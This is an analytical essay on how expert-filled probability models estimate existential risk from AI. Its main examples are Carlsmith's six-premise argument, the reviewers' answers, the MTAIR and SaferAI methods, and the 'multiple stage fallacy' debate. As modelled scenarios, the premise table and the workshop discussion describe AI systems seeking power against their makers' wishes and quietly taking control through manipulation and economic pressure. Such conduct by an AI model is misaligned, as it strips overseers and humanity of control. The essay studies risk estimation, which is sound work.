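# Structural and Parametric Disagreement in Expert-Filled Models of AI Catastrophe

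## What an expert-filled risk model is, and the two ways to disagree with it

An expert-filled risk model uses expert judgement to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened and so has no past frequency to measure. An analyst breaks the event into smaller ones, asks experts how likely each one is, and combines their answers by a fixed rule. In work on artificial intelligence (AI), the event is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

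An expert can disagree with such a model in two ways. She may accept the breakdown but disagree about the numbers, or she may think the breakdown itself is wrong. The difference matters because estimating the numbers more carefully does not fix a bad breakdown.

Asking experts only for a total probability does not separate the two kinds of disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers, asked directly about existential risk from AI, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. These totals do not show why researchers chose them. One who answered 2% might doubt that machines powerful enough to be dangerous will ever exist, expect them to exist but be docile, or trust people to switch off any that are not.

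### Decomposition and conditional probability

Decomposition means splitting one hard question into several smaller ones and combining the answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of it to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study's engineers used event trees, which start from a mishap such as a loss of coolant and follow each safety system as it works or fails. They also used fault trees, which start from the disaster and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

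The numbers along such a tree are conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the chance of B given that A has happened. A reactor core is very unlikely to melt on any particular day, but quite likely to if the coolant is gone and the backup pumps have failed. The chance that both A and B happen is P(A) times P(B | A). Multiplying P(A) by P(B) instead gives the right answer only when A doesn't change the probability of B.

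### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example for AI comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes six claims about the years up to 2070. They concern what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power (such as science or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The short labels in the table come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosopher's critique of the argument.

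| Premise | In plain words | Carlsmith's 2021 probability, given all the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
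| 4. Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This is a stage model: catastrophe needs every listed step, so the step probabilities multiply. Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5%.

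His reasons for doubt differ from step to step. He gave the second premise a 20% chance of being false because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work without anything that plans like an agent. On the fourth, he expected a good number of smaller accidents to come early and serve as warnings. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control.

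He treated all of this as tentative. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, his online posting of the draft, he told critics that his low and high inputs gave anything from 0.1% to 40%. A forecaster in the same discussion saw a practical benefit in going step by step. He said people tend to overrate the chance that a suggestive early event, such as a skirmish, leads to a dramatic later one, such as a war, and that writing out each link brings the estimate down. The forecaster added that a list of several separate, not-too-unlikely paths can mislead in the opposite direction.

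In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to above 10%. The note gives no new numbers for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he had changed his mind about. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at "significant (read: double-digit)". This estimate has no 2070 deadline and does not rest on the six premises, so it is only loosely comparable with his original 5%.

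### Structure and parameters

The structure of a risk model is its events, the links between them and the rule that combines them into a result. Jackson and colleagues use "architecture" for much the same thing, the choices made before anyone estimates a parameter. A parameter is a number that fills one slot in a given structure. Carlsmith's structure is his six events, each conditional on the ones before, and the rule that their probabilities are multiplied. His parameters are the six percentages.

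Parametric disagreement, then, is disagreement between people who accept the same structure and put different numbers in it. Open Philanthropy asked other AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own six probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* puts those answers into an interactive version of the argument, where the reviewers' median comes to 9.15%. A curve fitted to their spread places about one expert in ten above 17%. (A few entries are blank, because some reviewers were reluctant to accept the breakdown.)

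A disagreement that sounds radical can still be parametric. Thorstad mentions that one might deny the sixth premise because humanity's successors could be wiser and more numerous than humans. Someone who believes this can replace Carlsmith's 95% with 10% without changing the model's structure.

Structural disagreement is about which events, links, routes or outcomes the model should contain. The procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives experts no way to record it. They give a confidence interval for each parameter, and the interval reflects their uncertainty only "within the bounds of the model", so an expert could be sure of every number and still think the model badly wrong. The structure is also hard to check from outside the procedure; *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the causal graph as a strong assumption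 that is hard to validate fully.

Risk analysts have long made a similar distinction between model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) finds this distinction too coarse for judging how reliable a risk estimate is, since neither category covers arithmetic mistakes or a faulty background theory. It works well enough for sorting disagreements between experts, provided one is specific about what "structural" includes, since the word is used for five different complaints.

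### Five structural objections

The most familiar complaint is that the model leaves out a route to catastrophe. Carlsmith lists some himself. A developer might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when no strong incentive exists, or a system too limited to count as APS might seek power anyway. He guessed that such cases would add a percentage point or two to his 5%, and later told a critic that he did not think the ones he had named made up more than about half of the risk. An analyst can respond by building a larger model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), for example, includes several paths to advanced AI and several ways for things to go wrong.

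Other experts accept the steps but think that one unlisted cause drives several of them. For example, a reckless race between developers would make careless deployment more likely and a competent response less likely. Jackson and colleagues give an example from cyberattacks, where an AI system with useful skills for writing malware probably has useful skills for evading detection too, yet most current risk models treat such parameters as independent. Modelling the dependence soon takes much more work as parameters are added, because five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have forty-five.

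A different objection is about time order. Suppose an expert thinks the outcome depends entirely on whether a reliable method of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) arrives before or after the first dangerous deployment. Six yes-or-no questions with a single deadline in 2070 do not record when events happen before then, so they do not show which came first.

Another objection is that the model estimates the wrong outcome. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* argues that Carlsmith's framing is about avoiding catastrophe, when it should be about whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. By that standard, a world that reaches 2070 intact but one mistake from ruin has failed, though Carlsmith would count it as a success. The review compares this concern to that of Nate Soares, who objects to treating the risk as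 a conjunction of steps. Carlsmith also excludes disasters in which AI puts too much power in the hands of the wrong people. Someone who fears those most would want to estimate a different total risk, however the model divides it into steps.

Finally, an expert may find one of the events ill-formed. Premises 3 and 4 both refer to problems with the systems' objectives. Thorstad notes in passing that many such arguments assume artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals, which may not be obvious. If an expert thinks an AI system's "objectives" don't refer to anything definite, giving a low probability would be as misleading as giving a high one.

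Two experts can also read the same definition differently, which is a separate problem from any of these. Phrases like "strong incentives" and "much harder" are vague, and Carlsmith concedes that people who disagree about a premise may not have the same thing in mind. One way to check is to make the wording more precise and ask the experts again. If their answers then agree, they had disagreed about the wording and not about the world. But Carlsmith also points out that an overly precise premise covers fewer scenarios. The scenarios it excludes become omitted routes.

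### What a product of steps can express

Write S₁ to Sₙ for the listed steps, and define them so that all of them together amount to the catastrophe. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁) + P(catastrophe by omitted routes)

where an omitted route is any way for the catastrophe to happen although at least one listed step does not. The long product is the chain rule of probability, which is only the rule for "A and B" applied again and again. It assumes nothing about independence. Whatever an expert believes about the listed steps, some set of conditional probabilities reproduces that belief exactly.

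Ord and colleagues use the same rule to break up the chance that a scientific argument is sound. They multiply the probability that its theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct given both. They then drop the last condition, reasoning that whether the arithmetic is correct doesn't depend on the theory behind it. Dropping a condition requires a reason of this kind. Thorstad states Carlsmith's premises without their conditions, which is harmless when asking whether the premises are true but would mislead anyone who multiplied the resulting numbers.

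The chain rule largely answers two of the objections. Reversing the order of two events doesn't change their joint probability, because P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(B) × P(A | B). An objection about timing therefore succeeds only if the listed events leave something out, or if nobody can sensibly answer the questions in the order given. The product also remains correct when steps share a cause, as long as each answer is conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with even odds, and two steps each independently have an 80% chance if it is hard and 20% if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of both is 34%, because the first step happening is evidence that alignment is hard. An expert who takes this into account answers 68% for the second step and gets 34%, while one who answers 50% again gets 25%.

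A stage model can go wrong by leaving things out, including the outcome that people actually care about, by using ill-formed events, or by asking for conditional probabilities that people judge badly. Carlsmith recognized the last problem. He wrote that it is hard to imagine fully updating on the earlier premises, and that a general reluctance to give very high probabilities will lower the result as more premises are added. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But the two estimates are slightly inconsistent. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter version should give a probability at least as high, yet before rounding it gives 4.6% against 5.1%. Carlsmith regarded differences of that size as noise, but this one shows that even a careful author's conditional probabilities can be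 inconsistent with each other.

Omissions also affect the estimate unevenly. If the modeller leaves out a way for humanity to escape catastrophe, an expert who knows of it can lower the conditional probability at the step where it would help, but the model has no step where an expert can add a missing route to catastrophe. For that reason Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound, as did the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. This is correct only if the conditional probabilities are accurate, because an expert who overestimates each one can end up with a product well above the true risk.

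Three imaginary experts show how the two kinds of disagreement come apart. Their model has three steps, each conditional on the ones above it.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems exist | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| They seek power against their makers' wishes | 25% | 5% | 75% |
| Nobody stops them, and catastrophe follows | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Product of the steps | 10% | 2% | 30% |
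| Catastrophe by omitted routes | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Total | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Ana and Carla use the same structure, but their totals differ by a factor of three because they disagree about one parameter, how often such systems seek power. Good evidence about that parameter would bring their totals together. Ana and Ben give the same total, so they would appear to agree in a survey that asked only for totals. But most of Ben's risk comes from a route outside the model, perhaps one in which people gradually hand over control to systems that never seek it. Suppose engineers find a better way to stop rogue systems, and the probability at the third step falls from 50% to 25%. Ana's total would fall to 5% and Carla's to 15%, but Ben's would fall only to 9%.

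## What a fixed questionnaire records when an expert rejects the model

Ben could report the 8% that came from outside the model only because his table had a row for it. The form for reviewers of Carlsmith's report, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, had no such row. It did have plenty of room for objections in prose. Reviewers had to say whether the project's framing made sense to them, whether they objected to the definition of APS systems, and whether each section persuaded them. They also had to give a probability for each premise, conditional on the earlier ones, and then a total, but only for "scenarios where all of 1-6 are true". Just before the question about the total, the form included a reminder that Carlsmith would adjust his own total upwards for scenarios that don't fit the premises, but it had no question about what adjustment the reviewers would make.

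Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, filled in every slot of the questionnaire despite objecting to parts of the model. He was nervous about describing AI systems in terms of "objectives" and often preferred to talk about their behaviour. His example was a couch potato, who makes plans and understands how the world works, but whose idleness doesn't seem to depend on a delicate balance of goals. Carlsmith replied that couch potatoes do have objectives, and that the real question is whether anyone can build one that also outperforms people at science and strategy. Garfinkel also found it hard to picture $1 trillion of damage, which might mean a pandemic, a financial crash or the collapse of one very valuable company. He would rather have skipped premise 4 and estimated permanent disempowerment directly.

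The two men also meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel couldn't see how a simple feedforward network, in which information flows one way, could plan after training, while Carlsmith thought it could. Planning is part of the definition of an APS system, so Garfinkel's 30% for premise 1 may cover a narrower class of systems than Carlsmith's 65%.

His six answers were 30%, 80%, 15%, 50%, 30% and 75%. For the total, he wrote that they imply 0.4%, so the total adds no information to them. If he believed that some catastrophes bypass the premises, he had nowhere to enter a probability for them.

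### What twelve reviewers did

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the reviews online, including late ones added until July 2023, and tabulates each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format. The forecasts are old, but they show what happens to an objection when a reviewer has to express it in numbers. Each product below is a reviewer's six answers multiplied together.

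| Reviewer | Product of the six answers | Total the reviewer gave | Objection to the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% | None listed |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Blank | Under 0.001% | Ignores the links between human misuse and misaligned AI |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% | Wary of "objectives"; would skip premise 4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% | None listed |
| Wallace | Blank | 2% | None listed |
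| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2% | Wants a simpler argument |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% | None listed |
| Nanda | 9% | 9% | Wants early warning accidents as a separate variable |
| Levinstein | 11% | 12% | People might hand power to AI voluntarily |
| Lifland | 30% | 30%, or 35–40% for any catastrophe involving AI | Wants conditions for success; some scenarios missing |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | Worries that a long chain of steps misleads |
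| Soares | Blank | Over 77% | Survival is what needs many things to go right |

Nine of the twelve experts answered all six questions. Six of those nine objected to the model's structure, so a full set of answers is poor evidence that an expert accepts the model.

The blanks are hard to interpret too. Soares gave one probability for premise 1, one for something like premise 3, and one for everything after that. The computer scientist skipped premise 3. Carlsmith notes in his table that this reviewer may have misread the last premise, and that the answer to the first could mean either 99% or 0.99%. Wallace left only the last slot empty. His listed objections concern timelines and how developers will give AI systems their goals, so his blank may be unrelated to the model's structure.

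Kokotajlo's two numbers differ by 21 percentage points. Perhaps he included routes outside the six premises in his total, although the instructions excluded them. Or perhaps his conditional probabilities were too low to match his considered view of the whole, which is the error that people worried about long chains of steps would expect. The first explanation calls for a bigger model and the second for better questions, but we can't tell from the numbers alone which is right.

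A later version of the form partly addressed this. In 2023 the forecasting firm Good Judgment gave a very similar survey to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. The survey included an extra question on whether the product of their answers differed significantly from the overall probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. An expert who answers yes records that something is wrong with the questions, but not which one or why.

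### Where the 9.15% comes from

The interactive model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* is a kind of questionnaire. A visitor picks a time frame, sets a slider for each of Carlsmith's premises and reads off the product. The front page has no control for adding or deleting a step. Visitors can inspect the model's workings and download it, but it has about 150 objects, and the free edition of the software is limited to 101. That edition can still load the model and accept new inputs. Visitors can therefore record disagreement with the numbers in seconds, but they have to rebuild the model, probably with paid software, to record disagreement with the steps.

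The MTAIR team had good reason to want a shared model. They cite a decades-long dispute among environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Once the parties had a model to discuss, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. But they were deciding what to do with platforms that everyone could see, while the AI reviewers disagreed about which events a model should include.

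The interactive model shows "Null" for reviewers whose answers are incomplete. Its median of 9.15% sounds like the total of a typical reviewer.

The published figure looks like the product of the median answers to each question, a combination that no actual reviewer need have given. It is almost certainly not the median of the reviewers' own totals. The median answers are 70%, 80%, 65%, 65%, 50% and 85%, which multiply to 10%, or to 9.1% without Levinstein, whose review Carlsmith added only in July 2023. The median product among the nine complete sets of answers is 3.5%, and the median of all twelve stated totals is just under 3%.

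The same post also gives several different impressions of how widely the reviewers' opinions vary, depending on the settings of two menus. One menu selects whose answers to use, and the other sets how much uncertainty to put around them.

| Result in the post | Whose answers | Uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|
| 9.15% | Median of the reviewers | None |
| 10% of experts above 17%, and 5% above 27% | Median of all reviewers | Fitted to the reviewers' spread |
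| Half of experts below 1%, and 10% above 15% | Medians of "the selected reviewers", whom the post does not list | Fitted to the reviewers' spread |
| Median falling from 5% to about 0.75% | Carlsmith alone | Raised gradually from zero |

The second and third rows are so close that they could describe nearly the same curve. The large gap is between 9.15% and "half below 1%". It appears without any reviewer changing an answer, because adding uncertainty to each of several numbers lowers the median of their product.

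"Experts" is also a misleading word for what these curves describe. In the second row, one expert in twenty puts the risk above 27%, compared with three of the twelve reviewers in Carlsmith's table. This is largely because the MTAIR team fitted a separate curve to the answers for each question and drew from the six curves independently. A simulated expert can therefore answer one question like Kokotajlo and the next like Thorstad. Real pessimists tend to be pessimistic about several steps, and drawing independently loses that pattern. The team say that the answers are probably correlated and that their model leaves this out.

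### What happens when the blanks drop out

Excluding experts who left blanks selects for those who were willing to work within the model's structure. If a fraction r of the panel left blanks, excluding them changes the panel's average total by r × (A − B), where A is the average total among experts who answered everything and B is the average total the others would have given.

Usually nobody knows what overall probability the people who left blanks would have given, but Carlsmith's table includes totals from all three of them. Their average is about 26%, against about 14% for the other nine, so dropping them lowers the panel's average from 17% to 14%. Replacing the nine stated totals with the products of their individual answers, as the interactive model does, lowers it again to 11%, and Kokotajlo accounts for nearly all of that drop. The median rises slightly, from just under 3% to 3.5%.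 With only twelve people, who were never a random sample, the direction of these shifts means little. More generally, a dataset made up only of complete answers will always look as though everyone accepted the model's structure.

### What a dissenting expert can do

An expert who rejects the model has options besides leaving a blank. Suppose the panel is just Ana, Ben and Carla. Their true totals average 16.7%, and 8 points of Ben's 10% come from outside the model.

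| What Ben does | Ben's recorded total | Panel average |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the questions as worded | 2% | 14% |
| Declines | None | 20% |
| Raises his second answer from 5% to 25% so that the total comes out right | 10% | 16.7% |
| Reads the second step broadly, to include systems that people gradually put in charge, and answers 25% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Gives 80% for the first step and 12.5% for everything after it | 10% if the analyst accepts two answers, otherwise none | 16.7% or 20% |

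Answering the questions honestly as worded gives the lowest average. If Ben distorts one number instead, his total matches his view of the risk, but that parameter is wrong. His three answers are then the same as Ana's, so an analyst would predict that a better way to stop rogue systems would halve his risk, when it would really reduce it only slightly. If Ben redefines the second step, he is answering sincerely, but his answers are still the same as Ana's, and the analyst will average them with answers to a different question.

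Real reviewers did most of these things. Garfinkel openly redefined premise 3 when he wrote next to his 15% that he wasn't sure what counted as misaligned power-seeking and was assuming some minimum level of seriousness. Deliberate distortion is harder to spot because the expert has no reason to mention it. Kokotajlo could have distorted his answers to reach 65%, but his last two were already 95% and 98%, so he would have had to raise the product of the first four by about half.

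Soares used the shorter breakdown, and the MTAIR team suggest a similar one as an alternative model. Theirs merges premises 1 and 2 into a question about when advanced AI arrives, keeps premise 3, and merges the last three into the chance of a takeover. An analyst can convert six answers into three by multiplying, but can't convert three into six without asking the expert again. A panel that accepts both long and short answers can therefore still compare everyone on the short version.

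### When nobody has to fill in the slots

A comment under *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* summarises a workshop on the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a research fellowship in AI safety. The summary is one organiser's account and includes no count of how many people held each view, but almost all of it is about the model's structure.

The fellows discussed several kinds of takeover. In one, people delegate more and more to a system that seems well behaved and acquires its resources legally. In another, a system quietly takes power through manipulation and economic pressure. The $1 trillion of damage in premise 4 fitted these scenarios badly, since an AI system might gain control without causing much damage. The fellows also wondered whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion. Garfinkel had made much the same complaint about premise 4 in his review, and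 its recurrence in a separate discussion suggests a real fault in the premise.

Premise 3 caused more trouble. The fellows read "alignment is hard" as meaning that at least one misaligned APS system exists somewhere, and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. Careful developers might still have built aligned systems, which could help with defence. Anyone answering premise 4 therefore has to imagine several different worlds:

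P(premise 4 | premises 1–3) = the sum, over possible worlds w, of P(w | premises 1–3) × P(premise 4 | w)

To give one percentage, an expert has to average over several possible worlds in her head, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. Aligned systems might already be on guard, early accidents might have provoked a strong response, a misaligned system might improve itself too quickly for anyone to react, or progress might be slow but every system misaligned. Two experts who agree completely about what would happen in each world can give very different answers because they disagree about which world is likely. Several fellows wanted to split premise 3 into the chance that someone builds misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. They also wanted the model to cover in more detail whether developers can detect misalignment, since that affects what developers deploy.

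The fellows also raised catastrophes that involve no power-seeking agent, in which rapid technological or social change gets out of control without any single system causing it. No setting of the six sliders can represent these catastrophes.

Open Philanthropy asked for such objections, and Carlsmith's table has a column for them, so the original form is not to blame for their loss. They are lost later, when someone copies the percentages into a calculation without the comments.

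### Current practice

Later methods estimate the numbers much more carefully. Malcolm Murray and his colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI describe one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which they tested on cyberattacks that use large language models (LLMs). They choose the scenarios and build the risk model themselves. At least one specialist reviews each scenario, and the team revises it in response. They wait until after these revisions to ask experts to estimate how AI changes the parameters.

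The experts make their estimates using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first works alone, giving four numbers for every parameter at each of about five levels of AI capability: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the true value lies between them. The group then discusses the answers, and experienced forecasters question the experts about their reasons. Everyone can revise their estimates after the discussion, and the team combines this second set. One risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

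The specialists who review a scenario beforehand can get the model's structure changed. The experts who estimate the parameters can presumably complain during the discussion, but none of the four steps lets them add an event or redraw a link. The team say that a badly failed prediction should prompt a review of which variables the model includes, but that review would come well after the elicitation.

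Researchers have practical reasons to fix the structure first. If one expert's model has three steps and another's has seven, their answers don't match up step by step and can't be averaged. Changing a step late also means asking everyone again about that step and any that depend on it. Because elicitation takes so much work, an objection raised while it is under way is the hardest to act on.

To check whether a reviewer would catch bad numbers, the SaferAI team falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was due to assess, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, although the test involved one person. Researchers could test structure in a similar way, by deleting a necessary step or inserting a false one and seeing whether the reviewer notices.

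Their way of combining answers avoids one fault of the MTAIR curves. Each simulation run takes all its parameters from a single expert, so a pessimist's answers stay together. But they still leave out some dependencies. For example, the number of attackers doesn't rise with the chance that an attack succeeds, though they concede that it might in reality. An expert who thinks this link drives the risk can only raise one of the two numbers, and no one reading the results would know why. Jackson and colleagues found such gaps to be common. They add that the structure and the parameters of catastrophic AI scenarios are both in dispute, and that analysts usually leave this uncertainty implicit, in narrative discussion or a set of scenarios.

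To save time, the SaferAI team also tried replacing the experts with an LLM. They prompted it to play five cybersecurity specialists, each giving an estimate and a written rationale, and averaged the estimates. This makes blank answers unlikely, and blanks were one of the few signs in the older data that someone had rejected the risk model.

A cheaper improvement is already in the textbooks that the team cite. When any one of several routes is enough to cause an outcome, analysts normally include a "leak" term, λ, for routes that the model leaves out:

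P(outcome) = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₘ)

where p₁ to pₘ are the chances that each listed route succeeds. The SaferAI team set λ to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have probably missed some routes. Asking each expert for λ would add one question per outcome. Lifland effectively answered it without being asked. His 30% for the six premises and 35–40% for any catastrophe involving AI imply a leak of 7% to 14%, if the other routes are independent of the listed one. A leak term records how much risk an expert thinks the model has missed, but the expert still has to describe the missing route before anyone can add it.

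## Why pessimists say that multiplying stages understates the risk

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks that multiplying a long series of probabilities gives a low result for almost anyone who tries to sound reasonable, whatever the subject. A question about omitted routes would not have satisfied him. He made the case in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), to which Carlsmith added replies.

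Soares first worked within Carlsmith's model. He gave the three premises of its shorter version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining 23% was the chance that advanced AI would take longer than he expected. Carlsmith had given 65%, 35% and 20%, so their products differ by a factor of 17. The last premise, that deployed misaligned systems go on to disempower humanity, accounts for a factor of almost five, the difficulty of alignment for 2.7, and the arrival of the technology by 2070 for only 1.3.

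Much of their dispute is therefore about whether anyone would stop a dangerous system in time. Soares expects few warnings, because he thinks AI systems will pass quickly from being unable to do $1 trillion of damage to being able to kill everyone. He also expects society to waste any warning it gets, as he thinks it did with COVID-19. Carlsmith replied that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he could imagine research bans and a worldwide backlash. He cited the strong public reaction to the far smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. All of this is parametric disagreement, separate from Soares's complaint about the multiplication.

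### The pull towards 1 in 2ⁿ

Suppose someone feels unsure about each of n steps and answers 50% every time. The product is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps, about 1.5% for six and 0.1% for ten. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the values for three and six steps, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. He worried that the estimate came mostly from multiplying unsure answers in this way.

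MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named the error. *Multiple stage fallacy*, which sets out his account, divides it into three mistakes. People estimate later steps without fully imagining a world where the earlier ones have happened. They treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who wants a low total can get one by listing more steps.

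The standard example comes from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four, and prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 75%. Two more stages at 50% each would have given him only 25%. Trump didn't need to pass the sixth stage, a fight at the convention, because he won enough delegates beforehand.

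The example shows less than people often think. *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August 2015, and says the mistake was giving each of the last two stages 50%. But replacing those two numbers with the market's 75% for both together raises Silver's forecast only from 1.6% to 4.7%. One surprising nomination also can't show that forecasts of this kind are too low on average.

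The label is also easy to apply without finding a mistake. Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, who wrote *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Some readers who discussed the criticism could not see which of Kaufman's probabilities was supposed to be wrong.

Carlsmith's answers don't fit the charge of middling probabilities very well. If he had been pulled towards 50% on every question, cutting six premises to three should have raised his total about eightfold, but it stayed at about 5%. This is weak evidence, because he knew the first total when he worked out the second. His estimates of 35% and 20% are also below half, and a pull towards 50% would have made them too high. If some bias lowered them, it was more likely a failure to update on the earlier premises.

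Carlsmith replied that some arguments really do need many things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Multiplying is the right way to estimate the probability of that. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument into as many parts as it really has, and that three was close to the minimum for the argument about AI catastrophe: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Soares agreed that some arguments are like this, but thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to happen.

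### How far the later answers should rise

Soares's point about updating is harder to dismiss. If the first two or three stages on a list come true, whoever wrote it probably understood something, so the remaining stages should look much more likely than they did at the start. He suggests that the later probabilities should become so close to 1 that splitting those stages further would barely lower the total.

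Experts can check their own estimates for consistency. Splitting a step into smaller ones shouldn't change the total risk, so the probability of each step has to rise as the number of steps grows. An expert who believes the total risk is 77% has to average about 92% per step with three steps and 96% with six.

Soares tried the test on himself. He gave Carlsmith's six premises off-the-cuff probabilities, rounded to the nearest 5%, of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He took the drop from 77% as a sign that he had partly committed the fallacy too, and said his true estimate was higher than both figures. But the six premises cover fewer futures than the three premises do, so some of the eight-point drop may be legitimate, and rounding could account for several more points.

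Carlsmith accepted that passing the early stages should reduce uncertainty about the later ones. He was already considering revising his fifth premise, because worlds with $1 trillion of damage and worlds where humanity loses control may overlap more than he had allowed. As a general remedy, he proposed finding whatever makes the steps correlated and turning it into a premise. In Silver's case, that premise might be "Trump is a really effective campaigner", with some probability left for Trump winning even if he isn't. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates were a fast takeoff (a rapid jump in AI capability), a generally incompetent civilisation, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general. He could not see why the difficulty of alignment should be related to when AI arrives or how well society responds.

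Neither Soares nor Carlsmith settled how large the correction should be. Soares gave a good reason to raise the later answers but no way to calculate by how much. Carlsmith gave reasons for each of his probabilities, but a reader can't tell from them whether he had fully updated on the earlier premises.

### Restating the argument, and reversing it

Carlsmith's appendix also includes a positive version, with premises about things going well, to guard against the effects of wording. It gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that this is the same argument. If catastrophe needs all six premises to be true, humanity avoids it if any one of them is false, and someone who answers 50% throughout gets a 63 in 64 chance of survival, which is the same as a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith agreed that the positive version was mainly for readers who think skepticism is a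 virtue and so give any claim a low probability.

Soares wanted a model in which survival requires several things at once. In his illustration, humanity needs all three of the following to reach 2070 alive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5% and the risk of catastrophe 77.5%. Soares said that these weren't his own numbers.

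This is a survival-condition model, so answers near 50% now pull the probability of survival, rather than catastrophe, towards 1 in 2ⁿ. Six conditions at 50% each give a risk of 98.4%, whereas six stages at 50% each gave 1.6%. The person answering knows equally little in both cases, so the whole difference comes from whether the model requires every condition to hold for survival or every stage to occur for catastrophe.

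Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether humanity really needs all three conditions. There is surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. Write C for "all three conditions hold". Then

P(survival) = P(C) × P(survival | C) + P(not C) × P(survival | not C)

In Soares's example, P(survival | C) is 100% and P(survival | not C) is zero. If humanity instead has a 20% chance of surviving when at least one of the three conditions is not met, the risk falls from 77.5% to 62%. If that chance is 50%, the risk falls to 39%.

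Stage models omit some routes to catastrophe, while survival-condition models omit some routes to safety. Carlsmith thought the gap in his own model was modest, because almost any story in which AI systems seize power includes his last three premises, and the leading stories also include strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. His judgement covers only the stories people have thought of so far. Soares's example shows that the choice of structure can matter enormously, but not that survival needs all three conditions.

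### What the experiments show

The claim that people drift towards middling answers is psychological, and the pessimists mostly assert it from experience. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), for example, says that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, and reports 75% confidence that its claims are largely correct. Psychologists have tested several related claims, but they didn't ask people for conditional probabilities along a chain of causes, so applying their results to a stage model takes some inference.

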